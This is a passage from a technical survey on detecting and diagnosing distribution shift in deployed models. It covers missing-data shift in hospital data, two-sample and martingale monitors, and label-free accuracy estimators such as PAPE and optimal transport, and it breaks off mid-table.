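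The test on real missing data gave poor results. It used data from two hospitals in the eICU database, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, about 10% of whom died within 48 hours. Linear models trained on one hospital's data were used to predict deaths at the other. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so chance is 0.5. AUPRC summarises what share of the highest-ranked patients died, and chance is about 0.10 here.

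| Transferred model | AUROC, hospital 2 to 1 | AUPRC, hospital 2 to 1 | AUROC, hospital 1 to 2 | AUPRC, hospital 1 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 0.593 | 0.146 | 0.576 | 0.144 |
| Linear correction | 0.540 | 0.123 | 0.556 | 0.122 |
| Random masking | 0.555 | 0.126 | 0.511 | 0.109 |
| Imputation of all zeros | 0.500 | 0.097 | 0.500 | 0.099 |

The unadjusted model had the best AUROC and AUPRC in both directions, though most of the confidence intervals overlap. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably differ in much more than missingness, and that doctors choose tests according to the patient's condition, so the gaps in the data are unlikely to be random.

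According to the paper, 14.1% of patients at the first hospital are recorded as African American, compared with 7.1% at the second. The method treats this difference as missing data, as if the second hospital lost about half of such records. It is far more likely that the hospitals serve different populations. The method is designed to correct for changes in recording, so applying it to a change in population does harm here.

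### When imputation creates a shift

Filling gaps with a constant makes them indistinguishable from real readings of the same value. If a hospital replaces missing temperatures with 37.0°C, the filled rows look like those of patients who measured 37.0°C, just as silently stored zeros look like real zeros. The filled rows remain recognisable if the hospital uses −1, or an average such as 37.128°C when its thermometers report one decimal place. The constant then indicates that the reading was missing, but only to a model flexible enough to treat that value separately, which a linear model usually isn't. A monitor that rounds its inputs would also make 37.128°C look like a real reading.

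Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, observe that an imputation model learns from rows where a value is present but fills in rows where it is missing. If the chance that a value is missing depends on other inputs, the two groups of rows differ. When values are missing at random, the relation between the missing value and the recorded ones is the same in both groups, so this is covariate shift, with the imputed input as the label.

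An imputation model is trained on rows where a value is present but used on rows where it is missing. Importance weighting corrects for this difference by giving each training row a weight of (1 − η)/η, where η is the chance that its value is present. Suppose a blood test is on file for 80% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Younger patients then get a weight of 0.25 and older patients a weight of 4, because the model will mostly have to fill gaps for older patients.

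Shannon and colleagues tested the weights on eight datasets with three types of imputation model. Weighting reduced the typical error of the imputed values in 20 of the 24 combinations, by 3% on average, and the difference between the distributions of imputed and true values in 23, by 7% on average. Flexible models gained least, and weighting sometimes made neural networks worse, which fits the earlier evidence that weights matter less when a model can already learn the right relation. All the missing values were simulated. The benefit shrank as missingness depended more on unrecorded values, because the weights cannot correct for that dependence.

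Imputation can also make the reference accuracy misleading. Tsvetanova and colleagues used simulations and records of lung operations to compare methods of handling missing data across a model's development, validation and deployment. They found that common combinations of these methods give biased estimates of performance. If the deployed model will have to handle missing values, they recommend using the same imputation method in development and validation. If it will run only on complete rows, they recommend multiple imputation for any missing values in the development and validation data. A monitor that compares live accuracy with a reference accuracy may therefore report a change when only the imputation method differs.

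Statisticians often use the label to impute missing inputs in training data, because it helps to recover the relation between inputs and outcome, but the label is unknown in deployment. Rockenschaub and colleagues show that if the gaps depend on the outcome, this mismatch creates an artificial missingness shift even when the real missingness mechanism is the same in training and deployment.

### Gaps that carry information about the label

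Emergency patients with a brain injury may be unable to say whether they take blood thinners. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) uses this example to distinguish a prediction based only on the recorded values from one that also uses which values are missing. In the second, a missing answer about medication raises the estimated risk of brain injury.

Catoire and colleagues used data from 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, 147 of whom had severe injuries. Whether the patient had low blood oxygen was not recorded for 48 of the severe cases and 73 of the 531 others. Injuries were severe in 40% of the patients missing this record and 18% of the rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if staff skipped the measurement when a patient looked well, as Catoire and colleagues suggest they may. Without labels, it is hard to guess whether a missing value indicates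 a more or less severe injury.

Now suppose the hospital automates the measurement, leaving only random gaps for 5% of patients. The patients are the same, so 22% still have severe injuries, but that rate now applies to patients both with and without a gap. A model that learned rates of 40% with a gap and 18% without is wrong for both groups, even though the indicator is intact. Importance weighting applies the old rates to the new shares and estimates that 19% of patients have severe injuries. A monitor can detect that there are fewer gaps. If the number of gaps had stayed the same while their causes changed, the recorded inputs might have looked exactly as before.

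A model that ignores the pattern is somewhat less accurate but is protected from such changes. Catoire and colleagues point out that such a model is also harder to learn, because it requires assumptions about unrecorded values. In the Bordeaux data, separate models for each pattern had an average squared error of 0.165, against 0.228 for multiple imputation without indicators. This is weak evidence for using the pattern, because predicting a 22% risk for everyone would have had an error of 0.170.

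Rockenschaub and colleagues prove that if gaps in deployment depend on the outcome and that dependence has changed, there is no guarantee that the best predictor stays the same. If the deployed model will receive complete data, however, developers can use the training labels to correct for outcome-dependent gaps in the training data. In the paper's experiments on shifts where the best predictor may change, ignoring the pattern of missing values helped most when the gaps had been highly informative.

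Recent methods handle difficult patterns of missing data better than they handle changes in why values are missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) trains models to rely on inputs that are usually present when needed. For example, a decision tree might use an MRI result only for a group of patients who always have a scan. The paper notes that this can fail if the hospital changes who gets a scan, and that the method has little to learn from when missingness depends on unrecorded values. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) produces prediction intervals that contain the true value with a stated probability for each pattern of missing values, whatever the missingness mechanism. Such guarantees normally require the labelled data and the deployment data to follow the same distribution, so they may not hold if the mechanism changes.

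*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) addresses changes between hospitals. On GOSSIS, an intensive-care dataset, a standard method's prediction sets contained the true label for 90% of patients overall but only 82% of a group with few missing values. The paper's method finds the input whose rate of missing values differs most between hospitals, splits patients by whether that input is missing, and calibrates each group separately. This roughly halved the largest gap in coverage between groups, from 2.8–4.4 percentage points to 1.5–2.1. Choosing the input requires no labels, but it relies on a difference in how often values are missing, so it would not find an input that is missing equally often across hospitals but for different reasons.

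## Tests that detect a change and name its kind

Reweighting, random masking and score correction each suit one kind of change and can do harm under another. An engineer therefore needs to know whether anything has changed and how. A two-sample test can detect a change in the inputs without labels. Some monitors combine several tests to identify the kind of change as well.

### From a two-sample test to a monitor

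A two-sample test measures how surprising the differences between two sets of observations would be if both came from the same distribution. Here, the two sets are the reference inputs and a batch of deployment inputs. Setting up a monitor takes four steps:

1. Choose a representation, meaning the numbers to compare. These can be the raw inputs, the model's outputs, or features that a neural network extracts from an image.
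2. Compute a statistic, a single number that grows as the two sets become less alike.
3. Convert the statistic to a p-value, the probability of a value at least this large if nothing has changed.
4. Correct for the number of tests, and raise an alert if a p-value falls below the resulting threshold.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is the standard choice for a single input such as temperature. For each value, it computes the share of reference readings and the share of deployment readings at or below that value. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose readings that followed N(0, 1) now follow N(1, 1). The gap is largest at 0.5, which exceeds 69% of the old readings and 31% of the new ones, so the statistic is about 0.38. With 100 readings in each set, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so the test would almost always detect this change.

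DataEval's documentation page *Distribution Shift* compares several alternatives. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up squared gaps over all the readings, so it suits slow, diffuse changes such as sensor ageing. The Mann–Whitney test compares ranks, so it can miss a sensor that becomes noisier while its median reading stays the same.

A model with 20 inputs needs 20 KS tests. If the inputs are independent and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the inputs are related, but makes a small change in one input harder to detect. Testing inputs one at a time also misses changes in how they relate to each other, such as noise becoming correlated across a sensor's channels.

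With very large batches, a test can flag trivial changes. With 100 readings in each set, the KS threshold corresponds to an offset of about half a standard deviation. With a million, it corresponds to about a two-hundredth of a standard deviation, which would affect few models. One of DataEval's tests therefore calculates significance as if no batch had more than 75 cases.

### Outputs, learned features and trained classifiers

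Testing every pixel of an image separately would require a severe correction, so monitors for images usually compare something smaller.

An output test compares the deployed model's class probabilities, with one KS test per class. In the flu clinic, a model that diagnoses flu in every coughing patient flags 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others, so the share it flags is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the share of patients with flu. Under label shift, the flagged share therefore changes if and only if the frequency of flu changes. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) explain in *Failing Loudly* that the same argument works for more classes if the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class, is invertible. They also found that output tests detected many simulated changes that were not label shift.

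A related test compares how uncertain the model is about each case. It ignores a change in lighting that doesn't affect the predictions, but it also misses images that the model confidently misclassifies.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. An encoder, usually a neural network, first turns each image into a list of numbers. A kernel then gives every pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, typically k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is:

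MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both sets come from the same distribution, an old image is as similar to new images as to other old ones, so the terms cancel on average. To get a p-value, a permutation test pools the images, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a larger MMD than the original split.

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They fit it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If it classifies 120 of 200 held-out inputs correctly, the p-value is about 0.003, which is the probability of doing at least that well by random guessing. Engineers can then inspect the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues found that this test performed poorly with 100 or fewer new images. It also requires training a new classifier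 for every batch.

### Which tests detect which changes

Another study from the group that corrected the breast-screening scores compared output tests with MMD on medical images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, used four sets of images:

| Images | Task | Simulated changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PadChest chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Pneumonia frequency, sex ratio, mix of two scanners |
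| RSNA chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Pneumonia frequency, sex ratio |
| EMBED mammograms | Assign one of four breast densities | Density frequencies, mix of six scanners |
| RETINA, three merged sets of eye images | Detect diabetic retinopathy | Disease frequency, mix of the three sources |

For each change, they drew a fresh random reference set and a test batch with the altered proportions, ran the tests, and repeated this 200 times. A test's detection rate is the share of the 200 draws in which it found a significant difference. Reference sets had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 eye images or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each. Test batches ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, or from 50 to 250 exams for mammography.

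Output tests were clearly better at detecting changes in disease frequency. For the other changes, MMD was usually much better. Output tests detected fewer than 5% of the changes in sex ratio in the chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, they detected 25% of the scanner changes, while MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

In the published reviews of a shorter conference version, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2025), the researchers gave these detection rates for batches of 1,000 PadChest images:

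| Test | Pneumonia frequency | Sex ratio | Scanner mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| MMD on self-supervised features | 65% | 100% | 100% |

A test with a 5% threshold raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so a 5% detection rate for a change in sex ratio is no better than chance. Missing this change may be harmless, because it need not affect the model's average accuracy if the model is equally accurate on men's and women's X-rays.

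The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle changes. When the share of women in the RSNA images fell from 44% to 25%, encoders trained on labelled images missed the change even in large batches. Training a network only to detect pneumonia does less to preserve other information about a patient or scanner. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, for example by giving similar features to two randomly altered copies of the same image. They detected 85% of the sex-ratio changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. An encoder trained on everyday photographs did as well as encoders trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

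Because the tests have complementary strengths, Roschewitz and colleagues run both and apply a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected nearly every change more than 80% of the time. *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a similar combination for the health records of more than 143,000 patients at seven hospitals.

When nothing had changed, the tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended, though the output test's rate was somewhat higher for mammograms. The paper attributes this to small batches and uneven density classes. The rate may also be higher because the KS test assumes independent observations, and the four images in an exam come from the same woman.

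### Naming the change

The right response depends on the kind of change. Roschewitz and colleagues show this with a standard correction for label shift, which adjusts a model's probabilities to a new disease frequency. The correction restored calibration when the share of X-rays with pneumonia rose from 3% to 20%, but made calibration much worse when the share of images from one scanner rose from 40% to 90%.

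Their procedure for naming the change relies on P(X|Y) staying the same under label shift. (The paper's formula also holds P(X) fixed, which is a mistake. If more patients have pneumonia, more images show it, so P(X) generally changes too. The researchers acknowledged the error in their reply to a reviewer.) If label shift is the only change, a reference set with the new label frequencies should look like the new batch. The procedure checks this as follows:

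1. Run the combined test. If it finds no significant difference, report no shift.
2. Estimate the label frequencies in the new batch.
3. Drop reference images at random until the reference set has those frequencies.
4. Compare the features again with MMD. If the difference is no longer significant, report label shift.
5. If it is still significant, compare the outputs. If they differed before the adjustment and no longer do, report both label shift and covariate shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

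The flu clinic shows how step 2 can work without labels. If the model flags 38% of patients in January, then under label shift the share with flu is (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 30%. The researchers use a more general method by Wen and colleagues that works with probabilities. Let p(j|x) be the model's probability of label j for image x, and let wⱼ be the new frequency of label j divided by its old frequency. Under label shift, images like x become more common by a factor of Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x). Dividing by this factor undoes the shift, so the correct weights satisfy the following equation for every label i:

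average over the new batch of [p(i|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x)] = old frequency of label i

The method searches for the weights that come closest to satisfying all of these equations. Multiplying each old frequency by its weight gives the new one.

The procedure correctly identified label shift 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified changes of scanner or image source 89% of the time with 500 images, or 250 mammography exams. Combined changes were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the average was 85%, ranging from 75% for sex ratio and pneumonia frequency in PadChest to 100% for source and disease frequency in the eye images. In the conference version, which left out the RSNA images, Roschewitz and colleagues reported 75% for combined changes with 500 images.

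One possible reason for the difficulty is that step 3 discards data. If 4% of 2,000 reference images show pneumonia and the estimate for the new batch is 20%, the adjusted reference set can have at most 400 images. MMD is less sensitive with fewer images, so it may miss a subtle scanner change that coincides with a rise in pneumonia. The procedure would then report label shift alone.

Step 5 has a different weakness, because step 2 chooses label frequencies that fit the model's outputs. Suppose a fault in how the clinic records coughs makes the flu model flag 38% of patients. The procedure would still estimate that 30% have flu and build a reference set in which the model flags 38%. The difference in outputs would disappear even though flu was no more common. In practice, the output test compares whole distributions of probabilities, so it may still detect a fault that distorts them in a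 way that extra flu patients would not. A reviewer in the published exchange raised a similar concern, that a change in outputs might reflect poor performance on unfamiliar data and not a change in the labels. The researchers replied that this is why they also use features. Features can show that something other than disease frequency has changed, but not whether disease frequency changed as well.

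Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot separate a change of scanner from a change in the patient population. Both count as covariate shift, which here means only that the images differ for some reason besides disease frequency. No step checks whether P(Y|X) is the same. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the name whether to adjust a scanner or adapt the model to new patients, and the researchers suggest also monitoring records such as patients' ages and sexes. The experiments can't fully separate the two causes either, because the researchers changed the scanner mix by selecting different patients' images, and those patients may also have differed.

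### Monitors that accumulate evidence

A weekly test with a 5% threshold raises two or three false alarms a year. Martingale monitors instead limit the chance of raising even one, however long they run. A martingale is a sequence of values in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler cannot expect to profit. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so reaching 100 is strong evidence of a change.

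Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, apply this to robots. Whenever a new image arrives, they pair it with a random old one, shuffle the pair, and have a neural network predict which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, whatever its design or training. After n predictions, S of them correct, the martingale is:

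M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

Each correct prediction multiplies M by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. The two factors average to 1, which makes the bet fair. Thirteen correct predictions in a row are enough to raise M from 1 past the alarm threshold of 100. After each prediction, the new image joins the training data so the network can learn how recent images differ.

In 300 simulated runs with no change, the monitor raised two false alarms, within the 1% limit. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway as daylight gradually faded, the monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, after an average of 14 images. An earlier martingale method took 161 images on average and missed the change 34 times. In a test with a real robot, Luo and colleagues covered a docking target with one more white strip after each approach. The monitor raised an alert at the 21st approach, and the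 robot first failed at the 30th.

The absence of an alert is weaker evidence. With Luo and colleagues' formula, M tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, although they write that it would eventually grow large if the network's chance of being right were anything other than one half. A subtle change that allowed 60% accuracy might therefore never cause an alert. The monitor is also designed for gradual changes over repeated tasks, and it uses one image per task because consecutive video frames are too similar to count as separate evidence.

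### Which monitor responds first

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), Hindy, Luo and colleagues run several of these martingales at once to diagnose the cause of a change. In the taxiing simulation, one monitors the camera images and another monitors the aircraft's estimated distance and heading relative to the centre line. A worn camera should change the images but not the aircraft's path, whereas a new airport with a wider runway should change both.

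The paper simulates a failing sensor by gradually corrupting the images. It calls the corruption "noise", but the settings it gives describe a blur. It also tests images from a new airport and adds a third monitor for features that respond strongly to brightness. The table gives the average number of steps before each monitor raised an alert.

| Simulated change | Image monitor | Path monitor | Brightness monitor | Intended monitor was first |
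| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor degradation | 15.5 | 26.2 | No alert | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | No alert | 100% |
| Images half as bright | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

The image and path monitors eventually responded to every change, so the diagnosis depends on which monitor raises an alert first. Sensor degradation also sets off the path monitor because the model computes its estimates from the degraded images. A fault that immediately shifted all the estimates in one direction could therefore set off the path monitor first and be misdiagnosed as a new airport. The 1% limit applies to each monitor's false alarms when nothing has changed, not to wrong diagnoses.

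A correct diagnosis was valuable in the simulations. The figures below are the model's mean squared errors after each response, compared with 0.17 before either change.

| Response | Sensor degradation | New airport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain, weighting all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Retrain, giving recent data more weight | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replace the sensor | 0.175 | 0.759 |

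Retraining on degraded images recovered only part of the lost accuracy, as in the earlier example of a noisy sensor, and replacing a working sensor at a new airport achieved almost nothing. In longer simulations, Hindy and colleagues compared their method with scheduled maintenance that applied every remedy at fixed intervals. Scheduled maintenance averaged 3.5 to 5.6 crashes per 1,000 steps, depending on the schedule, while their method had none. Servicing twice as often as faults were expected did give a lower average error, but some faults still caused a crash before the next service.

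Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated changes don't fit neatly into covariate, label or concept shift. Prinster and colleagues use two martingales to distinguish covariate from concept shift. One monitors only the inputs, but the other needs the correct label for each new case, because it tests whether prediction errors still follow the expected pattern after importance weighting. An alert from the label-based martingale alone suggests concept shift. If both raise alerts, the method diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme for weighting to correct. A thermometer that reads two degrees high would probably set off both, because it changes the recorded temperatures and the infection rate at each recorded temperature. The method would then report an extreme covariate shift, although P(Y|X*) had changed.

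### What a change in the inputs leaves open

A test's statistic measures how far the inputs have moved, which may have little to do with the damage. In the running example, the model predicts whatever the sensor reads, and readings that followed N(0, 1) change in one of four ways:

| Cause of the change | KS statistic | Rise in squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reads 1 too high | 0.38 | 1 |
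| Population mean rises by 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Sensor adds noise of variance 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| True values spread out to variance 2 | 0.08 | 0 |

The offset and the noise do equal damage, but the noise is much harder to detect. The KS statistic reaches the 5% threshold with about 25 readings in each set for the offset and more than 500 for the noise. In each case, a harmless population change produces the same statistic, so a lower p-value does not mean accuracy is more likely to have fallen.

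Rabanser and colleagues found harmless changes in real images too. They trained a model to recognise objects photographed from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The tests easily detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. The tests also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), which also appeared harmless.

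The tests also cannot show what happened to the labels. Tasche notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) that unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to determine even the label frequencies. Step 2 of the naming procedure can estimate disease frequency only because it assumes label shift.

Knowing the new label frequencies helps, but can also mislead. When more feverish patients arrive, which is covariate shift, infections usually become more common. A thermometer that reads two degrees high changes the inputs but not how common infections are. DataEval suggests that changed inputs with unchanged label frequencies are characteristic of covariate shift, so this rule would wrongly classify the faulty thermometer as covariate shift.

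## Estimating accuracy without labels

A performance estimator, unlike a two-sample test, estimates accuracy itself or another score such as F1. It can make up for the missing labels by reweighting reference cases, using the model's own probabilities, taking labels from similar reference cases, or applying a copy of the fault to reference cases.

### Importance weighting

As an estimator of accuracy, importance weighting is a weighted average over the labelled reference cases:

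estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, where w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model is right about reference case i and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody knows the two densities, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, pool the reference and deployment inputs and train a classifier to predict which set each input came from. If h(x) is its probability that x is a deployment input, and the sets contain n_s and n_t cases, the weight is:

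w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

With sets of equal size, a reference case with h(x) = 0.75 has a weight of 3.

The estimate is right on average if covariate shift holds, the weights are accurate, and the reference data cover the deployment inputs. Engineers often cap the weights to stop a few cases from dominating the average. Capping makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 5, a group that has become ten times as common counts as if it had become only five times as common.

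The weights can also depend on the label. Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with a method called SEES, based on their sparse joint shift assumption. It searches for weights w(x, y) that depend on the label and at most a few inputs, and that make the reweighted reference inputs match the deployment inputs:

P_t(x) ≈ Σ_y w(x, y) P_s(x, y)

For the company whose cancellations rose in some states and fell in others, the weights would depend on state and cancellation. On real datasets with natural shifts, SEES reduced estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard methods. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) introduces a method that was much more accurate than SEES in tests with linear models, where a few inputs had shifted and P(Y|X) had not.

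### Confidence-based estimates

A classifier that gives a patient a 90% probability of infection is in effect predicting that its diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right. Its *confidence* is the probability of the class it chooses. The simplest estimator, average confidence, is the mean of this number over the deployment cases:

estimated accuracy = average of max_k p(k|x)

Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence needs no reference data once the model is running, but the model has to be calibrated on the deployment data. For example, it must be right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%.

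Garg and colleagues proposed a variant that doesn't require the probabilities to be right. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of reference cases, and 10% of reference cases have a confidence below 0.62. If 25% of deployment cases fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 25%. The variant assumes that the link between low confidence and error stays the same in deployment.

A detector's confidence can stop matching its accuracy when conditions change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies radar detectors facing new kinds of clutter, the unwanted echoes from sea or land. If a detector reports a target in 40% of echoes and only 20% contain one, it must be wrong on at least 20% of echoes. Yet it may be almost certain of every decision, and an estimate based on average confidence would then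 put the error rate near zero.

Zang and colleagues replace the detector's decisions with the label frequencies in the training data. They match the model's output probabilities to those labels so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, and use that distance as the estimated error rate. This is also optimal transport, but it matches outputs to labels and assumes that the classes are as common as before. Suppose the flu clinic's model is certain that every coughing patient has flu and that no other patient does. The estimated error rate would rise from 16% to 28% in January, because the share of patients the model flags rises from 26% to 38% while the assumed share with flu stays at 10%. The true error rate is 20% in both periods.

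On the radar data, the method consistently beat other label-free estimators. On census data, Białek and colleagues found that an earlier estimator of the same form did worse than assuming accuracy had not changed. The results may differ because label frequencies were more stable in the radar data.

Another remedy is to calibrate more carefully before deployment. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constant is chosen so that average confidence on the reference data equals accuracy. If some classes are rare, a single constant can leave the model overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore fit a separate constant or threshold for each predicted class.

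The tests covered 197 shifts, of which 190 were artificial corruptions of small photographs and seven were skin-lesion collections from other institutions. Class-specific fitting reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.45 to 2.93 percentage points for the most accurate calibration method, and the error in estimated F1 from 21.25 to 13.95 points across all the methods. But all the fitting uses reference data. When the deployment data contained only the two rarest classes of photograph, the error in estimated accuracy fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful.

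### Recalibrating for a new population

Covariate shift alone can spoil calibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives an 80% probability of infection to every patient in a group, but 90% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones are infected. If the reference data contain equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated for this group. If 80% of the group's patients in deployment are older, only 74% are infected, but the model's average confidence is still 80%.

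Białek and colleagues correct this by combining confidence with importance weights, in a method called PAPE:

1. Estimate the weights with a classifier, as above.
2. Fit a new calibration curve to the reference labels, using those weights. In the example, younger patients get a weight of 0.4 and older ones 1.6, so the curve maps a score of 80% to 74%.
3. Apply the curve to the model's scores on the deployment data.
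4. Average the resulting chances that each prediction is right.

The recalibration curve changes only the accuracy estimate, not the model's predictions. By the paper's Theorem 3.2, the error in estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error remaining on the deployment data. If the recalibrated probabilities are off by 0.03 on average, the estimate is within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy.

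The same probabilities give estimates of other scores. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of predicted positives plus the number of actual positives. Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 cases, and the recalibrated probabilities add up to 28 for the flagged cases and 6 for the rest. We then expect 28 true positives and 34 actual positives, so the estimated F1 is 56/74, or 0.76. (The paper's appendix first divides the true positives by the number of predicted positives, which would make its formula wrong.)

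Estimates based on probabilities also vary less than those based on right-or-wrong outcomes. A case with a 90% chance of a correct prediction always contributes 0.9 to a confidence estimate, but either 0 or 1 to importance weighting. Białek and colleagues show that, with no shift and perfect calibration, using probabilities can only reduce the variance. In one test with batches of 100 to 5,000 cases, small batches made every method less accurate and affected importance weighting most.

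Their main test used US census data from 50 states, with five prediction tasks and five types of model. They trained models on data from 2015, used 2016 as reference data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After they excluded small datasets and very poor models, 959 combinations and 36,557 batches remained. The errors below are in units of each score's normal random variation between batches. For a model with 80% accuracy, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points.

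| Estimator | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change assumed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibration without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even if performance were perfectly stable, assuming no change would give an error of about 0.8, because measured performance varies from batch to batch. PAPE is therefore close to the best one could expect, though its lead over weighting is small. For changes of up to two units, assuming no change was accurate enough.

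PAPE also came first on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark that divides tabular data into familiar and unfamiliar populations. But the labelled data used to fit the estimators in that test included some of the unfamiliar population. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) reports that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many simulated covariate shifts, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case.

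Neither of the two main tests included deliberately broken sensors or pipelines. Białek and colleagues state that PAPE does not work if P(Y|X) changes, which for a deployed model means P(Y|X*). Suppose the model in the earlier example, where a pipeline silently stores half of the X values as zero, gives probabilities of 20% and 80%. Its confidence is 80% on every case, before and after the fault. Average confidence, PAPE and importance weighting all estimate accuracy at 80%, but the true figure is 65%, so agreement between these estimators is weak evidence that they are right.

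### Borrowing labels with optimal transport

Decker and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that each case has kept its label while its recorded input has moved. Let π(i, j) be the amount of weight that goes from reference input xᵢ to deployment input zⱼ. Optimal transport chooses these amounts to minimise:

Σᵢⱼ π(i, j) ‖xᵢ − zⱼ‖²

Each of the n_s reference cases distributes a total weight of 1/n_s among the n_t deployment cases, so that each deployment case receives a total of 1/n_t. Each deployment case is then assigned the label of the reference case that gives it the most weight, and the estimated accuracy is the share of predictions that match these assigned labels.

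Suppose three reference patients had temperatures of 37, 38 and 39°C, and only the third had an infection. Three new patients have thermometer readings of 39, 40 and 41°C. Pairing new and reference patients in order of temperature gives the smallest total squared difference, 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Pairing the two patients at 39°C would raise the total to at least 18. The new patient at 39°C is therefore given the label "no infection" from the reference patient at 37°C. This is right if the thermometer reads two degrees high, and probably wrong if the new patients really have fevers.

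When label preservation holds approximately and the pairing is right, the estimate has the 2ε bound given earlier.

Pairing can also be imperfect. When each case has many input values, even its closest match may be quite different, and the match's label may have little to do with the model's prediction. The model can then look inaccurate even when nothing has changed. For speech recordings with more than 50,000 values each, Decker and colleagues matched activations inside the neural network instead of the raw inputs, which improved the performance estimates significantly.

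### Why the churn estimates failed

These assumptions explain the errors that Leest and colleagues found on churn data, given earlier. When behaviour changed, the cancellation rate at each activity level stayed the same, so importance weighting was almost exact. Optimal transport was far off because the borrowed labels included about as many cancellations as before, although more users were now likely to cancel. Many correct predictions of cancellation would therefore have counted as mistakes.

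When the join failed, weighting put more weight on reference users who really were inactive, so it overestimated cancellation among rows with zero activity. Optimal transport correctly kept the overall cancellation rate and had the smallest error. Some error is expected because a row with zero activity no longer shows which kind of user it came from, and only the other inputs can guide the pairing.

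When both changes occurred together, weighting still counted faulty zeros as real inactivity, and transport still did not account for the rise in cancellations. The estimate that assumed no change was the most accurate of the three, and its error was smaller than under either change alone. This suggests that the two changes had partly offsetting effects on F1, so the estimate did best by coincidence and could have been the worst of the three with a different mixture of the changes.

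### Replaying a known fault

Leest and colleagues propose using what the pipeline records about its own operation. If its logs show which joins failed, engineers can make the same proportion fail in the labelled reference data and score the model on the result. The paper covers six kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the pipeline must record | How to replay it on reference data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing field | Which values were missing before imputation | Delete the same extra share and apply the deployed imputation |
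| Failed join | Which rows found no match | Delete every input that comes from the joined table |
| Stale snapshot | The age of the stored data | Substitute stored values from an equally old snapshot |
| Lag in an event stream | The delay in processing events | Drop the latest events and recompute the inputs |
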